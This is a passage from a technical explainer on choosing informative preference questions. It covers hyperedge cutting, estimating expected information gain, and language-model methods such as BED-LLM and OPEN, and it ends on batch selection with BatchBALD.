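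EC² assumes that exactly one decision suits each person, but often several do, as when a viewer would be happy with any of a dozen films. Comparing hypotheses in pairs is then not enough. Suppose camera X suits customers 1 and 2, Y suits 2 and 3, and Z suits 1 and 3. Any two customers have a camera in common, so no pair gets an edge, even though no camera suits all three.

Javdani, Chen and colleagues (2014), in *Near Optimal Bayesian Active Learning for Decision Making*, solve this with hyperedges, which can join more than two hypotheses. Their method, hyperedge cutting, first merges hypotheses that suit exactly the same decisions into groups. It then draws a hyperedge through every combination of k groups, repeats allowed, that no single decision covers, and weights it by the product of the groups' probabilities. Like EC², it then repeatedly asks the question that removes the most weight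 until none is left.

The size k is at most one more than the largest number of decisions that suit any one hypothesis. In the camera example, each customer has two suitable cameras, so k is 3, and a single hyperedge connects all three customers. When no decisions overlap, k is 2 and the method is the same as EC².

Javdani and colleagues tested it on 1,682 films from the MovieLens ratings, which they placed in a ten-dimensional space of tastes and grouped into clusters. A simulated viewer had a target film and, when shown two films, always picked the one closer to the target. The system had to find a cluster containing the target.

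| Setting | Hyperedge cutting | EC² | Binary search | EVOI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 clusters, each film in 2 | 6.7 questions | 8 | 8.5 | 10.3 |
| 12 clusters, each film in 4 | 5.3 questions | 6.4 | 7.4 | 8.8 |

The researchers let EC² and binary search stop as soon as one cluster contained every remaining film, so the differences come from which questions each method chose. In another test, a robot had to locate a button by touch. EVOI did as well as hyperedge cutting, probably because two or three touches were usually enough and there was little to plan.

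However, computation time grows exponentially with k. In the film test it was 0.03 seconds at k = 2, 2.5 seconds at k = 4 and up to two minutes at k = 5. The original guarantee, k ln(1/p_min) + 1, also came from the flawed theorem and needs the same factor of 4.

Decision region edge cutting, which several of the same researchers introduced in 2015, avoids the large hyperedges by setting up a separate EC² problem for each decision. In the problem for camera X, customers 1 and 2 form one class and customer 3 another. Solving any one problem is enough to act, so the method multiplies the fractions of edge weight left in each and selects the question expected to reduce that product most. The product reaches zero as soon as one problem is solved. The computation grows with the number of decisions rather than exponentially with their overlap.

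### Logistic answers and continuous θ

The guarantee for fixed sets also holds for real reward models, which have continuous weights and usually logistic answers. Krause and Guestrin state it for discrete variables, but the argument uses only the entropy of the answers, which are still binary, and their independence given θ, which the logistic model assumes. Greedy selection by joint EIG therefore gets at least 63% of the information in the best batch of comparisons, provided the EIG is computed accurately. In a linear Gaussian model, where the answers are numbers, the guarantee also extends to policies, because the answers don't affect which question is best.

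The bounds for interactive questioning mostly fail or become useless under the logistic model. Binary search cannot eliminate any value of θ, because no answer rules one out. EC² can still treat each pattern of answers as a hypothesis, but N questions have 2^N patterns, all of them possible. The least likely pattern has a probability of at most 1/2^N, so the corrected bound is at least 5.5N + 4 times the number of questions the best policy asks. This bound is uninformative, because a system that never repeats a question asks at most N.

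Chen, Hassani and colleagues (2015), in *Sequential Information Maximization*, analyse greedy information gain directly, without a substitute objective. They allow persistent noise, where repeating a question returns the same wrong answer, so errors cannot be averaged out. They show that the greedy policy still gets close to the most information possible when the noise channel, which turns a person's true answer into the one the system receives, satisfies a separability condition. Roughly, people whose true answers differ must still be distinguishable from the answers received. The greedy policy can fail when separability is too low, and the paper gives examples where it picks uninformative questions.

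Under the logistic model, people with opposite preferences answer near-ties in almost the same way. With β = 1 and a reward gap of 0.1, people who prefer option a pick it 52% of the time, and people who prefer b pick a 48% of the time. A list with many near-ties therefore has almost no separability, and a designer would have to remove those pairs before relying on this kind of result. The optimality result of Pallone and colleagues doesn't cover logistic noise either. For interactive questions under the logistic model, the support for greedy EIG comes more from experiments than from theorems.

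## Estimating information gain when the posterior cannot be computed

Greedy selection keeps its 63% guarantee for a batch of comparisons only if the system computes EIG accurately. That is easy in the holiday example, which has four possible people. A reward model with ten continuous weights allows infinitely many, and after a few answers modeled with a logistic function, its posterior has no simple formula. The system then has to use a sample of plausible people, and its EIG estimates depend on how it draws and uses that sample.

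### The logarithm of an average

EIG is an average, over people θ and their answers y, of a difference between two logarithms:

EIG(q) = E[ log₂ p(y | θ, q) − log₂ p(y | q) ]

The response model directly gives the first probability, that of the answer given θ. The second is the average of this probability over the values of θ the person might have.

Monte Carlo estimation approximates an average over a distribution by averaging over random draws from it. The estimate is correct on average, however few draws the system makes. Its logarithm is too low on average, because an underestimate lowers the logarithm more than an equally large overestimate raises it.

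The standard method is nested Monte Carlo:

1. Draw N people from the current beliefs and simulate an answer from each.
2. For each simulated answer, draw M more people and average the probability that they would give the same answer.
3. Take the difference of the two logarithms for each answer, and average the N differences.

In the earlier pair, half of people pick option a 90% of the time and the other half pick it 10% of the time, so the true EIG is 0.531 bits. With M = 1, the inner average is 0.9 or 0.1 with equal chance. The mean of the two logarithms is −1.74, whereas the logarithm of the true average, 0.5, is −1. The estimate is therefore 0.74 bits too high on average, at 1.27 bits, which exceeds the 1-bit maximum for a two-option comparison.

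Increasing N alone does not help, because the estimate settles on the wrong number. Rainforth, Cornish and colleagues prove in *On Nesting Monte Carlo Estimators* (2017) that N and M must both grow without limit for the estimate to converge in general. The error shrinks in proportion to 1/√N + 1/M, and it is most efficient to increase M in proportion to √N. Ten times the accuracy then takes 1,000 times the computation, compared with 100 times for an ordinary average. *On the Pitfalls of Nested Monte Carlo* (2016) reports a test on a simple problem with a logarithm and a known answer, in which the error shrank at the predicted slow rate.

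Each further level of nesting makes this worse. With two levels, as when a system uses sampling to plan two questions ahead, making the estimate ten times as accurate takes at least 10,000 times the computation.

EVOI has the same structure with a maximum in place of the logarithm. Its estimates also tend to be too high, because the option that looks best in a small sample is often one whose value the sample overestimates.

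### A short list of answers removes the nesting

When the answer can take only a few values, the system can estimate the probability of each answer once instead of starting again for every simulated reply. Rainforth and colleagues show that this restores the ordinary rate of convergence. For comparisons, it leads to a simple formula. Draw N people from the posterior, let pₙ be the probability that person n picks option a, and let p̄ be the average of these probabilities. Then

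EIG(q) ≈ H(p̄) − (1/N) · [ H(p₁) + … + H(p_N) ]

where H(p) is the entropy of a two-way choice with probability p. This is the answer form of EIG, with the same sample supplying the predictive entropy and the noise term.

Suppose three sampled people would pick option a with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. The average probability is 0.5, so the predictive entropy is 1 bit. The entropies for the three people are 0.469, 1 and 0.469 bits, which average 0.646, so the estimated information gain is 0.354 bits. If all three would pick a with probability 0.5, the estimate would be 0.

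Scoring 1,000 pairs with the same 1,000 sampled people requires a million win probabilities, which takes very little compute with a small reward model. Reusing the sample saves less compute for batches, because ten comparisons together have 1,024 possible answer patterns.

The formula still contains the entropy of an estimated average, so it has a small bias, this time downwards. The table shows each method's average result over many runs for the earlier example of the two camps, where the true EIG is 0.531 bits.

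| People in the average | Nested Monte Carlo | Formula for comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.27 bits | 0 |
| 10 | 0.58 bits | 0.48 bits |
| 100 | 0.536 bits | 0.526 bits |

An EIG estimate from one sampled person is always 0, because there is no second person whose answers could differ. With 100 people, the two biases are about the same size, but nested Monte Carlo needs a fresh inner sample for every simulated answer.

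The system only has to identify the highest-scoring question, which is easier than estimating every score accurately. In one turn of a Twenty Questions game, Choudhury and colleagues found that the ranking of five candidate questions was the same with 10 samples as with 85, although the scores were still changing.

Dinkel and colleagues use the same sampled parameters to score every candidate design. Sampling error then affects all the scores alike, so much of it cancels when one score is subtracted from another. They resample these differences many times, count how often one design beats another, drop the designs that nearly always lose, and draw more samples only for the rest. They built the method for engineering simulations, where each sample takes a lot of computation, but it would also suit the late stage of a preference conversation, when the best questions may differ by only a few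 thousandths of a bit.

### Samples from the posterior

All of this requires the system to draw samples from its posterior. Bayes' rule gives the posterior only up to the unknown denominator p(y | q), which a Markov chain method does not need. The Metropolis-Hastings method starts from some θ and repeatedly proposes a small random change. If the new θ has a higher posterior probability, the chain moves there. If its probability is half as high, the chain moves there half of the time. The denominator cancels because the method uses only the ratio of the two probabilities. After enough steps, the values of θ it has visited are a sample from the posterior.

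Successive draws from a Markov chain resemble one another, so 10,000 steps may carry only as much information as a few hundred independent draws. If two very different kinds of person fit the answers equally well, a chain that takes small steps can sample only one kind. The system will then underestimate EIG because the sampled people are too similar. The chain also has to run again after every new answer.

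Particle methods avoid most of the rerunning. As in OPEN, the system keeps a set of sampled people, called particles, and reweights them after each answer. But the weight gradually concentrates on fewer particles. This is usually measured by the effective sample size, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared weights. If the holiday assistant starts with 1,000 particles, the effective sample size falls to 735 after the user answers "beach" and to 562 after a second "beach".

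The effective sample size is at most about the number of particles divided by 2ᴷ, where K is the information gained in bits, measured by the KL divergence from prior to posterior. After ten bits, 1,000 particles have an effective sample size of about one.

*Causal Preference Elicitation*, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, has a full set of repairs for this. The unknown θ there is a causal graph, meaning a diagram of which variables directly affect which. Each question asks an expert whether the first variable of a pair affects the second, the second affects the first, or neither directly affects the other. Each particle is a whole graph. The method works as follows:

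1. Start with graphs that an ordinary data-analysis method considers plausible.
2. After each answer, reweight the graphs by the response model.
3. When the effective sample size falls below a threshold, draw a new set of graphs in proportion to their weights, which duplicates the good ones.
4. Alter the duplicates with Metropolis-Hastings steps that add, remove or reverse a link, so that the set stays varied.
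5. Keep the pairs whose link is most uncertain, score these with the weighted version of the EIG formula, and ask about the best.

The acceptance rule in step 4 compares the starting probabilities of the old and new graphs, so a sample from the starting distribution is not enough. Many data-analysis methods cannot supply these probabilities.

In a test on 11 signalling proteins, with 500 graphs and 853 observations, asking 40 questions removed about 14 errors from the average graph, measured against a reference network with 17 links. EIG beat random questions, uncertainty sampling and a fixed list of questions ranked by their initial EIG. On a problem with 50 genes, the fixed list was competitive for short conversations, but EIG was clearly ahead after 100 questions. A program simulated the expert in every test. When the program's errors differed from the assumed ones, for example because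 it favoured one direction, EIG still did at least as well as the alternatives.

### Replacing the posterior with a bell curve

Another approach is to approximate the posterior with a Gaussian, as the Fisher information designs do, but this is reliable only after many answers. The usual version, the Laplace approximation, centres the Gaussian on the most probable θ and sets its covariance from the curvature of the log posterior there.

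To see what can go wrong early, suppose the system knows almost nothing about a pair, so its belief about the reward gap between a and b is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 10. The person picks a once, under the logistic model with β = 1. The true posterior is skewed because this choice nearly rules out large gaps in favour of b but gives no evidence against large gaps in favour of a. The table compares the true posterior with the Laplace approximation and with a Gaussian that has the same mean and standard deviation as the true posterior.

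| | True posterior | Laplace | Matched Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean gap | 7.8 | 3.4 | 7.8 |
| Standard deviation | 6.2 | 4.9 | 6.2 |
| Chance that the person really prefers b | 5% | 24% | 10% |
| EIG of asking the same question again | 0.21 bits | 0.53 bits | 0.36 bits |

Both approximations would make the system too likely to repeat itself, and the Laplace approximation would have the larger effect. Dinkel and colleagues note that Laplace methods are efficient but generally biased, and require derivatives that some models cannot provide.

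A Gaussian that takes less compute gives each weight its own variance and ignores correlations between weights. Comparisons are mostly about trade-offs, so this loses a good deal of information. Suppose two weights each start with variance 1, and the system learns for certain that they are equal. The variance of their difference falls from 2 to 0, but a Gaussian that treats the weights as independent sets it to 1. The system will then ask about a trade-off that the person has already settled.

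### Gaussian processes

A reward model built from weighted features requires the designer to choose the features. A Gaussian process instead puts the prior directly on the reward function. Its kernel, k(a, c), gives the prior covariance between the rewards of options a and c, so that similar options get similar rewards. *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (2024) derives nine such models for preference and choice data and notes that kernels also exist for images and graphs.

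Houlsby and colleagues fit comparisons into this framework by treating "a or b?" as a yes/no classification of the pair. The reward gap for one pair and the gap for another have the covariance

k(a, c) − k(a, d) − k(b, c) + k(b, d)

so a classifier that uses this expression as its kernel for pairs (a, b) and (c, d) is a preference model. It is automatically consistent, in that swapping a and b turns a 70% preference into 30%.

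These models usually assume that the person picks a with probability Φ(g), where g is the reward gap in units of the noise and Φ is the area under the bell curve. After the system replaces the posterior with a Gaussian, its belief about g has a mean m and a standard deviation s. The predictive entropy is then H(Φ(m/√(s² + 1))). For the noise term, the entropy curve is so close to a bell shape that a standard approximation is

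C/√(s² + C²) · exp(−m² / (2(s² + C²))), with C² = π·ln(2)/2 ≈ 1.09

A pair with m = 0 has an EIG of about 0.04 bits when s = 0.3 and 0.67 bits when s = 3, so a system that maximizes EIG tends to choose balanced pairs it knows little about.

*Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022), a work on teaching robots from human feedback, objects that Houlsby and colleagues' model takes pairs as input, which doubles the number of input dimensions, and predicts the outcome of a comparison instead of a reward. A robot needs the reward to choose its next action. The model's kernel is derived from a single reward function, so the system can recover the reward up to a constant, but it has to do so in a separate computation. The time needed for standard Gaussian process calculations also grows with the cube of the number of comparisons, so the method suits one person answering 50 questions better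 than a company with 100,000 labels.

### Neural reward models

The reward models that companies use to train chatbots are language models with billions of parameters. That is too many for a Markov chain to explore, and a full covariance matrix would be too large to store. Developers commonly use an ensemble instead. They train several copies of the model from different random starting points, or on different random subsets of the data, and treat the copies as samples from the posterior. Each copy gives a win probability for the pair, and the formula for comparisons uses these probabilities to estimate the expected information gain.

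Small ensembles give rough scores. If five copies are drawn independently from the two camps above, the EIG estimate averages 0.43 bits instead of 0.53. One time in 16, all five belong to the same camp and the estimate is 0.

Assuming that the copies of a reward model are independent is also optimistic, because they usually start from the same pretrained network and learn from the same labels. They can therefore share a mistake, and the score is then low where a label would help. When the copies disagree, the cause may be training noise or arbitrary extrapolation, as Park and Collins suspected of their robot's reward models.

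A second option is to freeze all of the network except the last layer and keep a posterior over only that layer's weights. The last layer computes the reward as a weighted sum of features that the frozen layers extract from the reply, so the matrix calculations for weighted sums apply again. The posterior covers uncertainty about the weights but not about whether the features are the right ones. Mukherjee and colleagues assumed a weighted-sum reward for Dope. Han and colleagues' plug-in design needs no posterior.

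Updating after each answer is also difficult. Reweighting five copies soon leaves one with nearly all the weight, and retraining them takes hours. Developers therefore usually collect labels in large batches and retrain between batches, so the scores within a batch don't account for answers from that batch.

### Bounds on EIG

A system can also train a second model to approximate the probability it cannot compute. *Variational Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design* (Foster, Jankowiak and colleagues, 2019) proposes four estimators of this kind. Nested Monte Carlo makes a new estimate for every simulated answer without using the others. A trained approximation shares information across answers, so the computation grows with N + M instead of N × M. If the approximating family includes the true distribution, the error shrinks at the ordinary Monte Carlo rate.

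One estimator learns a distribution s(θ | y) that guesses the person from the answer. Putting this guess in place of the posterior gives

E[ log₂ s(θ | y) / p(θ) ] = EIG − E[ KL( p(θ | y) ‖ s(θ | y) ) ]

The KL divergence is never negative, so the left-hand side is a lower bound. Training is simple, because whatever raises the bound also improves the guess. For the destination question, the EIG is 0.278 bits and the true posterior puts 80% on the named trip. A guess of 70% gives a bound of 0.241 bits. Overconfident guesses lower the bound much more, to 0.076 at 95% and −0.34 at 99%.

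Approximating the answer's overall probability instead gives an upper bound, because any error makes the score too high. If the system estimates that people will say "beach" 60% of the time when the true figure is 50%, the destination question scores 0.308 bits. The true EIG therefore lies between 0.241 and 0.308 bits. If one question's lower bound is above another's upper bound, the first question is certain to have the higher EIG.

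| What the system learns | Relation to EIG | When it suits |
|---|---|---|
| The person, given the answer | Lower bound | Few parameters, many possible answers |
| The overall probability of each answer | Upper bound | Many parameters, few possible answers |
| A good way to pick the inner samples of nested Monte Carlo | Upper bound that tightens with more samples | When accuracy matters more than speed |
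| Both the answer's overall probability and the response model | Neither | When the response model can only simulate answers |

Comparisons are the clearest case in which the model has many parameters but the query has few possible answers. The system can estimate the overall probability of each answer directly from the sample, so it gains little from training a network to predict it. Learned estimators are more useful for free-text answers. They also help when something else about the person, such as their mood, affects the reply and the system can simulate that effect but cannot calculate the probability of a given reply.

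Contrastive bounds need no extra model. The system draws a person, simulates their answer, and then draws L decoys who had nothing to do with it. It averages the probability of the answer over all L + 1 people and compares this with the probability for the real one:

E[ log₂ ( p(y | θ₀) / ((p(y | θ₀) + … + p(y | θ_L)) / (L + 1)) ) ] ≤ EIG

This is nested Monte Carlo, except that the inner average includes the person who produced the answer. That raises the average, so the method underestimates the information gain instead of overestimating it. In the two-camp example, the score is 0.27 bits with one decoy, 0.49 with ten and 0.526 with 100. With L decoys the score can't exceed log₂(L + 1), so measuring ten bits takes at least 1,023 decoys. Foster and colleagues used this kind of bound in a method for optimising designs in 2020, and policies that plan whole conversations use a version of it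 for a series of questions.

A lower bound never overstates how much information a question offers, but it can make good questions look alike. Dinkel and colleagues found that including the real person in the average tended to shrink the differences between designs. Leaving that person out usually exaggerated the differences, which made it easier to choose between designs. They observed this in engineering problems and did not prove it in general.

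*Certified Bayesian optimal experimental design* (2026) uses the Fisher information to derive upper and lower bounds on expected information gain, with no nested sampling and only a few gradient evaluations. The bounds are meant for nonlinear models and non-Gaussian priors, where nested sampling needs the most computation.

### BED-LLM

In the methods so far, a designer specifies θ and the response model. BED-LLM, which Choudhury and colleagues presented at ICLR 2026, gets both from a language model. It needs no training and works with any model whose next-word probabilities are available.

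A language model can produce a joint distribution over people and answers by proposing a person and then predicting that person's answer, or by predicting an answer and then guessing the person. The two orders would be equivalent for a true probability distribution, by the same symmetry that gives EIG its several forms, but with a language model they give very different results. BED-LLM proposes the person first, because the method then needs probabilities only for a short list of answers. The reverse order requires the entropy of a free-text description of a person, which is much harder to compute and may mean little, since the same person can be described in different words.

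Each turn has five steps:

1. The language model lists candidates that fit the conversation so far. A prompt asks for a varied list, and candidates that survived the previous turn stay on it.
2. For each candidate and each earlier question, the method looks up how likely the model considers the answer that the user gave. If any of these probabilities is below 0.2, the candidate is dropped. The rest get equal weight.
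3. The model proposes questions.
4. For each question, the method reads the model's answer probabilities for every candidate and applies the sample formula for EIG.
5. The method asks the question with the highest EIG and adds the answer to the history.

The main test was Twenty Questions, with 100 targets in each of three categories and six language models. BED-LLM aimed for 15 candidates and 15 questions per turn, and a separate copy of a language model gave the answers. On average, BED-LLM raised the success rate by 37.4 percentage points compared with simply prompting the model to ask good questions. The table gives success rates with GPT-4o, including versions of BED-LLM with one part changed.

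| Method | Animals | Celebrities | Things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompting | 45% | 45% | 34% |
| Prompting with step-by-step reasoning | 62% | 63% | 49% |
| BED-LLM | 93% | 86% | 64% |
| Predictive entropy instead of EIG | 88% | 64% | 49% |
| The language model picks the question itself | 70% | 50% | 42% |
| Answer first, then person | 70% | 55% | 26% |
| No filtering of candidates | 25% | 52% | 19% |

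With 100 targets, each figure has a standard error of up to five points. The gap between EIG and predictive entropy on animals could therefore be due to chance, but the gap on celebrities is too large to be chance. Filtering matters most. Without it, the method did worse than plain prompting on two of the three sets, even though it still maximised EIG.

The noise term adds no calls to the language model, because it uses the same probabilities as the other term. Playing all 100 animal games with Qwen2.5-72B, an open model, took about two and a half hours, compared with 26 minutes for plain prompting and 41 hours for the version that predicts the answer first.

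In the second test, on film preferences, Choudhury and colleagues had a language model turn the film ratings of 200 real people into paragraphs describing their tastes. Another model then played each person. BED-LLM asked five multiple-choice questions, each with "none of the above" as an option, and recommended ten films after every answer, which the model playing the user rated from 1 to 5. BED-LLM's recommendations scored higher than those from plain prompting, most clearly when different kinds of model asked and answered. Choosing questions by predictive entropy did no better than plain prompting. The gains were smaller than in Twenty Questions, where most questions have a definite answer.

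### OPEN

OPEN (2024) gives the language model a smaller role. GPT-4 proposes the ten features of a news article and turns the chosen comparison into plain English, with two invented articles as examples. Sampled weights, not GPT-4, represent the beliefs. Each option in a question has exactly two of the ten features, so there are 990 possible comparisons, few enough to score them all.

Handa and colleagues tested OPEN with about 40 participants per method. After answering the questions, each participant chose one article from each of 15 pairs of real articles, and the researchers measured how quickly each method learned to predict those choices. OPEN did best overall. Given the same questions and answers, its Bayesian model predicted choices better than GPT-4 did. OPEN's questions also led to better predictions than comparisons written by GPT-4 when the Bayesian model made the predictions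 for both.

Removing the plain-English step made the results much worse, because participants had to read lists of feature codes, and one reported being "thoroughly confused". EIG doesn't account for this loss because it assumes that a person understands every question equally well. When GPT-4 made the predictions, its own open-ended questions beat all comparisons by a wide margin, but OPEN's Bayesian model cannot use free-text answers. OPEN also can't learn about anything missing from GPT-4's ten features.

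### Are a language model's outputs beliefs?

EIG measures the expected reduction in uncertainty, so it is meaningful only if the probabilities used to compute it reflect real uncertainty. Choudhury and colleagues document several ways in which a language model's probabilities do not reflect real uncertainty.

- **Overconfidence.** When the researchers drew 200 famous people from a model after two questions, the draws piled up on a few names such as Vincent van Gogh, though thousands of people would have fitted.
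- **Forgetting.** After learning that the person was male, GPT-4o-mini still listed Angela Davis and Rosa Parks among 15 candidates. These errors became more common as conversations got longer.
- **Sensitivity to irrelevant text.** Once the model knows who the candidate is, the earlier conversation should not change its answer to a factual question about that candidate. Adding the conversation to the prompt nevertheless lowered the success rate in 13 of 15 combinations of model and category.

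The model's direct prediction may also be inconsistent with its predictions for each candidate. Suppose three candidates would answer "yes" with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, but the model directly predicts "yes" with probability 0.95. Subtracting the noise term (the average entropy of the candidates' answers, 0.646 bits) from the entropy of the direct prediction gives −0.36 bits, but a true EIG cannot be negative. BED-LLM avoids this by always averaging over its candidates' predictions.

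The repairs introduce new problems. The method considers only the profiles the model has proposed, so with fifteen equally weighted candidates its uncertainty is at most 3.9 bits. The filter also discards evidence. A candidate that would have given the user's answer 25% of the time keeps the same weight as one that would have given it 95% of the time, whereas Bayes' rule would favour the second by almost four to one. A candidate that would have given it 15% of the time is removed. Removal does little harm when the answers are facts about animals, but if a user misreads one question about films, the filter could remove the right profile immediately. The model might propose that profile again in a later turn, but the same answer would remove it again.

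All six language models in these tests date from 2024, and newer ones may forget less and list more varied candidates. But better models alone would not make the probabilities match how people answer. In the film test, language models produced both the predicted answers and the "real" ones, so the test cannot show how closely either resembles a person's. Choudhury and colleagues describe a method by Wang, Zollo and colleagues (2025) that trains a language model on past questions and answers so that its probabilities fit real replies. This requires past conversations on the same subject, which a system given a new kind of question does not have.

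## Searching large question spaces and asking in batches

A system can choose only from the questions it has scored, and a realistic catalogue has far more questions than the system can score. With 10,000 options there are about 50 million pairs, and estimating the EIG of every pair from 1,000 sampled people takes 50 billion win probabilities. At a billion per second, the user would wait 50 seconds before each question, or nearly six days with a million options. EVOI takes even longer to compute, and Vendrov and colleagues report that an exhaustive search took over a day for a catalogue of 1,682 films.

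### Scoring a shortlist

The simplest remedy is to score a random pool of pairs and ask the best one. A pool of 1,000 pairs almost certainly includes one from the top 1%, and has a 63% chance of including one from the top 0.1%. On average, its best pair ranks about 50,000th out of the 50 million. That is good enough only if many pairs are nearly as good as the best one. In a test with 200,000 books, Vendrov and colleagues found that random pairs made much worse questions than deliberately selected pairs. They suspect that most pairs of books differ too little, or that readers' tastes vary too little in their model.

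A designer can also filter the options before forming pairs. The five options with the highest expected reward make only ten pairs, and a question with high EVOI usually includes at least one good option. But options that look good on average may all suit the same people, as laptops B and C do. In the film test, the best pair among the top five films did well as a first question. However, using this rule throughout a conversation took nine questions to cut regret to a tenth of its starting value, compared with six for exhaustive search.

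### Adding one option at a time

Greedy construction builds a set one option at a time, as in Viappiani and Boutilier's search by expected utility of selection (EUS). Choosing a pair from 10,000 options this way takes about 20,000 scores, while scoring every possible pair takes about 50 million.

In the laptop example, the greedy method starts with B or C, which tie at 0.55. If it starts with B, it adds D, because B and D together are worth 0.8 as a set to offer. It never reaches the pair A and D, which is worth 1, because neither has a high value alone. This matters little here, because B and D make an equally good question, and one round of query iteration turns them into A and D.

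This works for scores like EUS, which give a value to a single option. A single option has no EIG because it isn't a question, so a system that maximises EIG has to fix one option, such as the current favourite, and then search for the best option to compare it with. That requires computing 10,000 scores but excludes every pair without the fixed option.

### Searching by gradient

Both methods still go through the whole catalogue. Vendrov and colleagues avoid most of that work by letting the options be imaginary during the search. Suppose that the question offers options x₁ to x_k, and that the system will recommend yᵢ if the person picks xᵢ. With m sampled people θ₁ to θ_m, the value of the question is

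(1/m) · Σ_j Σ_i P(xᵢ chosen | θ_j) · r(yᵢ, θ_j)

When each yᵢ is the best recommendation for its answer, this is the PEU. Under the logistic model it changes smoothly as the options' features change, so the system can improve a question by small steps:

1. Sample people from the current beliefs.
2. Start with made-up options, which are lists of feature values that need not match any real item.
3. Compute how a small change in each feature would change the value, move every feature in the direction that raises it, and repeat.
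4. For each possible answer, find the real item that best suits the people who would give it, and ask about those items.

Step 4 is Viappiani and Boutilier's replacement T, which loses nothing when answers are free of error and little when they are fairly reliable. Vendrov and colleagues warn that instead taking the real item nearest to each made-up one could turn an informative pair into two real items that differ only in a feature the user doesn't care about.

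The fastest version uses the made-up options both as the question and as the recommendations, and looks at the catalogue only in step 4. A more careful version alternates between improving the question and fetching the best real items for it. The table gives the average time, in seconds, to choose one question on a 12-core workstation.

| Catalogue | Options per question | Greedy | Alternating version | Fastest version |
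|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,682 films | 2 | 0.01 | 2.56 | 0.88 |
| 200,000 books | 2 | 0.14 | 2.24 | 0.78 |
| 1 million books | 2 | 4.26 | 2.96 | 0.94 |
| 1 million books | 5 | 17.62 | 3.14 | 1.00 |

The last two rows use 500 sampled people. The gradient methods are slower on small catalogues, but their running time barely grows with the number of items.

Vendrov and colleagues tested the questions on simulated people who answered according to the logistic model. With 5,000 artificial items, the alternating version cut average regret from 10.45 to 1 in five questions, while greedy construction and query iteration took seven. With the films, all three methods and exhaustive search took six questions to cut regret to a tenth of its initial value. A much simpler rule, which samples two hypothetical people from the current beliefs and asks the user to choose between their favourite films, took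 five. Exhaustive search already finds the best one-step question, so its result reflects the limits of choosing one question at a time.

The gradient methods can also get stuck, because the value has many local peaks. With the books, they fell behind when they started from imaginary options that split the sampled readers into equal groups. They became competitive when they started from the favourites of randomly sampled readers, a rule that had also done well on its own.

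The method also finds questions about attributes, such as "comedy or drama?", where the person assumes that everything else is equal. Vendrov and colleagues described 10,307 films by 100 tags and added a penalty that pushes each option towards a few tags. With one tag per option and few options, the resulting question was close to the best possible, but greedy construction did better with more tags per option or more options. Some of the chosen tags were informative but odd to ask about. For example, knowing whether somebody likes "predictable" films helps to predict their ratings, but few people would describe their taste that way.

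Robotics researchers also construct options. According to *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* (2026), they synthesise pairs of robot trajectories, ask people which is better, and learn reward functions from the answers.

### Letting language models write the candidates

Gradient search needs options described by numbers and a way to convert those numbers back into something a person can judge. For chatbot replies, designers usually generate candidates with language models and then score them, as BED-LLM does with its questions.

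In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) had 30 open-weight models from 12 families answer every prompt. To vary the replies, they told each model to favour helpfulness, truthfulness or honesty, chosen at random. The 30 replies to a prompt form 435 pairs, which a small reward model can score easily. Writing the replies takes the most compute, and most of them are never compared, so the researchers suggest choosing which models to ask instead of asking all of them.

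The score can rank only the candidates the models generate. If all 30 replies to a medical question are cautious, comparing them can't show how much caution the person wants.

### Why the highest scores repeat each other

Companies usually collect labels in batches because many annotators work at once, so the system has to choose a whole batch before it sees any answers. Scoring each question separately and sending out the highest scorers can fill the batch with near-copies of the same pair of replies, because similar questions have similar scores.

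Suppose the holiday assistant must send ten questions at once. It has ten wordings of the destination question, each 80% accurate and worth 0.278 bits. It also has ten questions on unrelated matters, such as breakfast or room size, each 78% accurate and worth 0.240 bits. Choosing the ten highest scores would select all ten wordings of the destination question. Their scores add up to 2.78 bits, but the ten answers together give only 0.93 bits, because there was only 1 bit to learn. The ten unrelated questions together would give 2.40 bits.

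The right score for a batch is its joint information, the mutual information between θ and all b answers together:

EIG(q₁, …, q_b) = H[y₁, …, y_b] − Σ_i Σ_θ p(θ) · H[y_i | θ, q_i]

The noise term for a batch is the sum of the separate noise terms, as in the proof of diminishing returns. The first term is the entropy of the whole pattern of answers, which is smaller than the sum of the separate entropies whenever one answer helps to predict another. *Scalable Batch Acquisition for Deep Bayesian Active Learning* (2023) proves that the sum of the separate scores exceeds the joint information by the total correlation of the answers, a standard measure of how much a group of variables depend on one another. For two destination questions, the excess is 0.556 − 0.460 = 0.096 bits, which is the information one answer gives about the other.

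### Building the batch greedily

There are about 3 × 10⁷⁰ ways to choose ten pairs from 50 million, so the system builds the batch one question at a time, each time adding the question that most increases the joint information. The 63% guarantee for fixed sets applies to this method. *BatchBALD* (Kirsch, van Amersfoort and Gal, 2019) made it practical for neural networks. For every sampled θ, BatchBALD stores the probability of each pattern of answers to the questions chosen so far. To score a new question, it multiplies these by the probabilities of the new answers and averages over the samples, without recomputing the stored probabilities.

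The number of possible answer patterns grows exponentially with batch size. In tests on images with ten or more possible labels, Kirsch and colleagues used every pattern for about the first four images and then switched to 10,000 sampled patterns. A comparison has two possible answers, so a batch of 13 comparisons has only 8,192 patterns.

The researchers compared joint scoring with choosing the ten images that had the highest separate BALD scores in each round. On a standard set of handwritten digits, joint scoring needed a median of 200 labels to reach 95% accuracy, while separate scoring needed 250. Joint scoring did nearly as well as choosing one image at a time. When the researchers added two slightly altered copies of every image, separate scoring did worse than random selection, but joint scoring coped with them.

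If the system represents its beliefs by k equally weighted values of θ, the joint score of a batch can't exceed log₂ k bits, which is about 2.3 bits for an ensemble of five reward models. Once a batch gets close to that limit, every remaining question adds almost nothing to the score, so the choice between them is nearly arbitrary.

Joint scoring can also choose the same question twice. *Big Batch Bayesian Active Learning by Considering Predictive Probabilities* (2025) gives an example of BatchBALD doing this with noisy labels, and proposes a score that directly penalises similar points. Repetition can be useful, since a second destination question adds information when a different annotator answers it.

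### Cheaper ways to avoid repetition

Joint scoring takes a lot of computation for large batches. In *Stochastic Batch Acquisition for Deep Active Learning*, Kirsch, Farquhar and colleagues (2021) measured the time needed to choose images from a pool of 10,000. BatchBALD, which scores images jointly, took 566 seconds to choose ten images and over eight hours to choose 500. Scoring images separately and taking those with the highest scores took 0.2 seconds in both cases.

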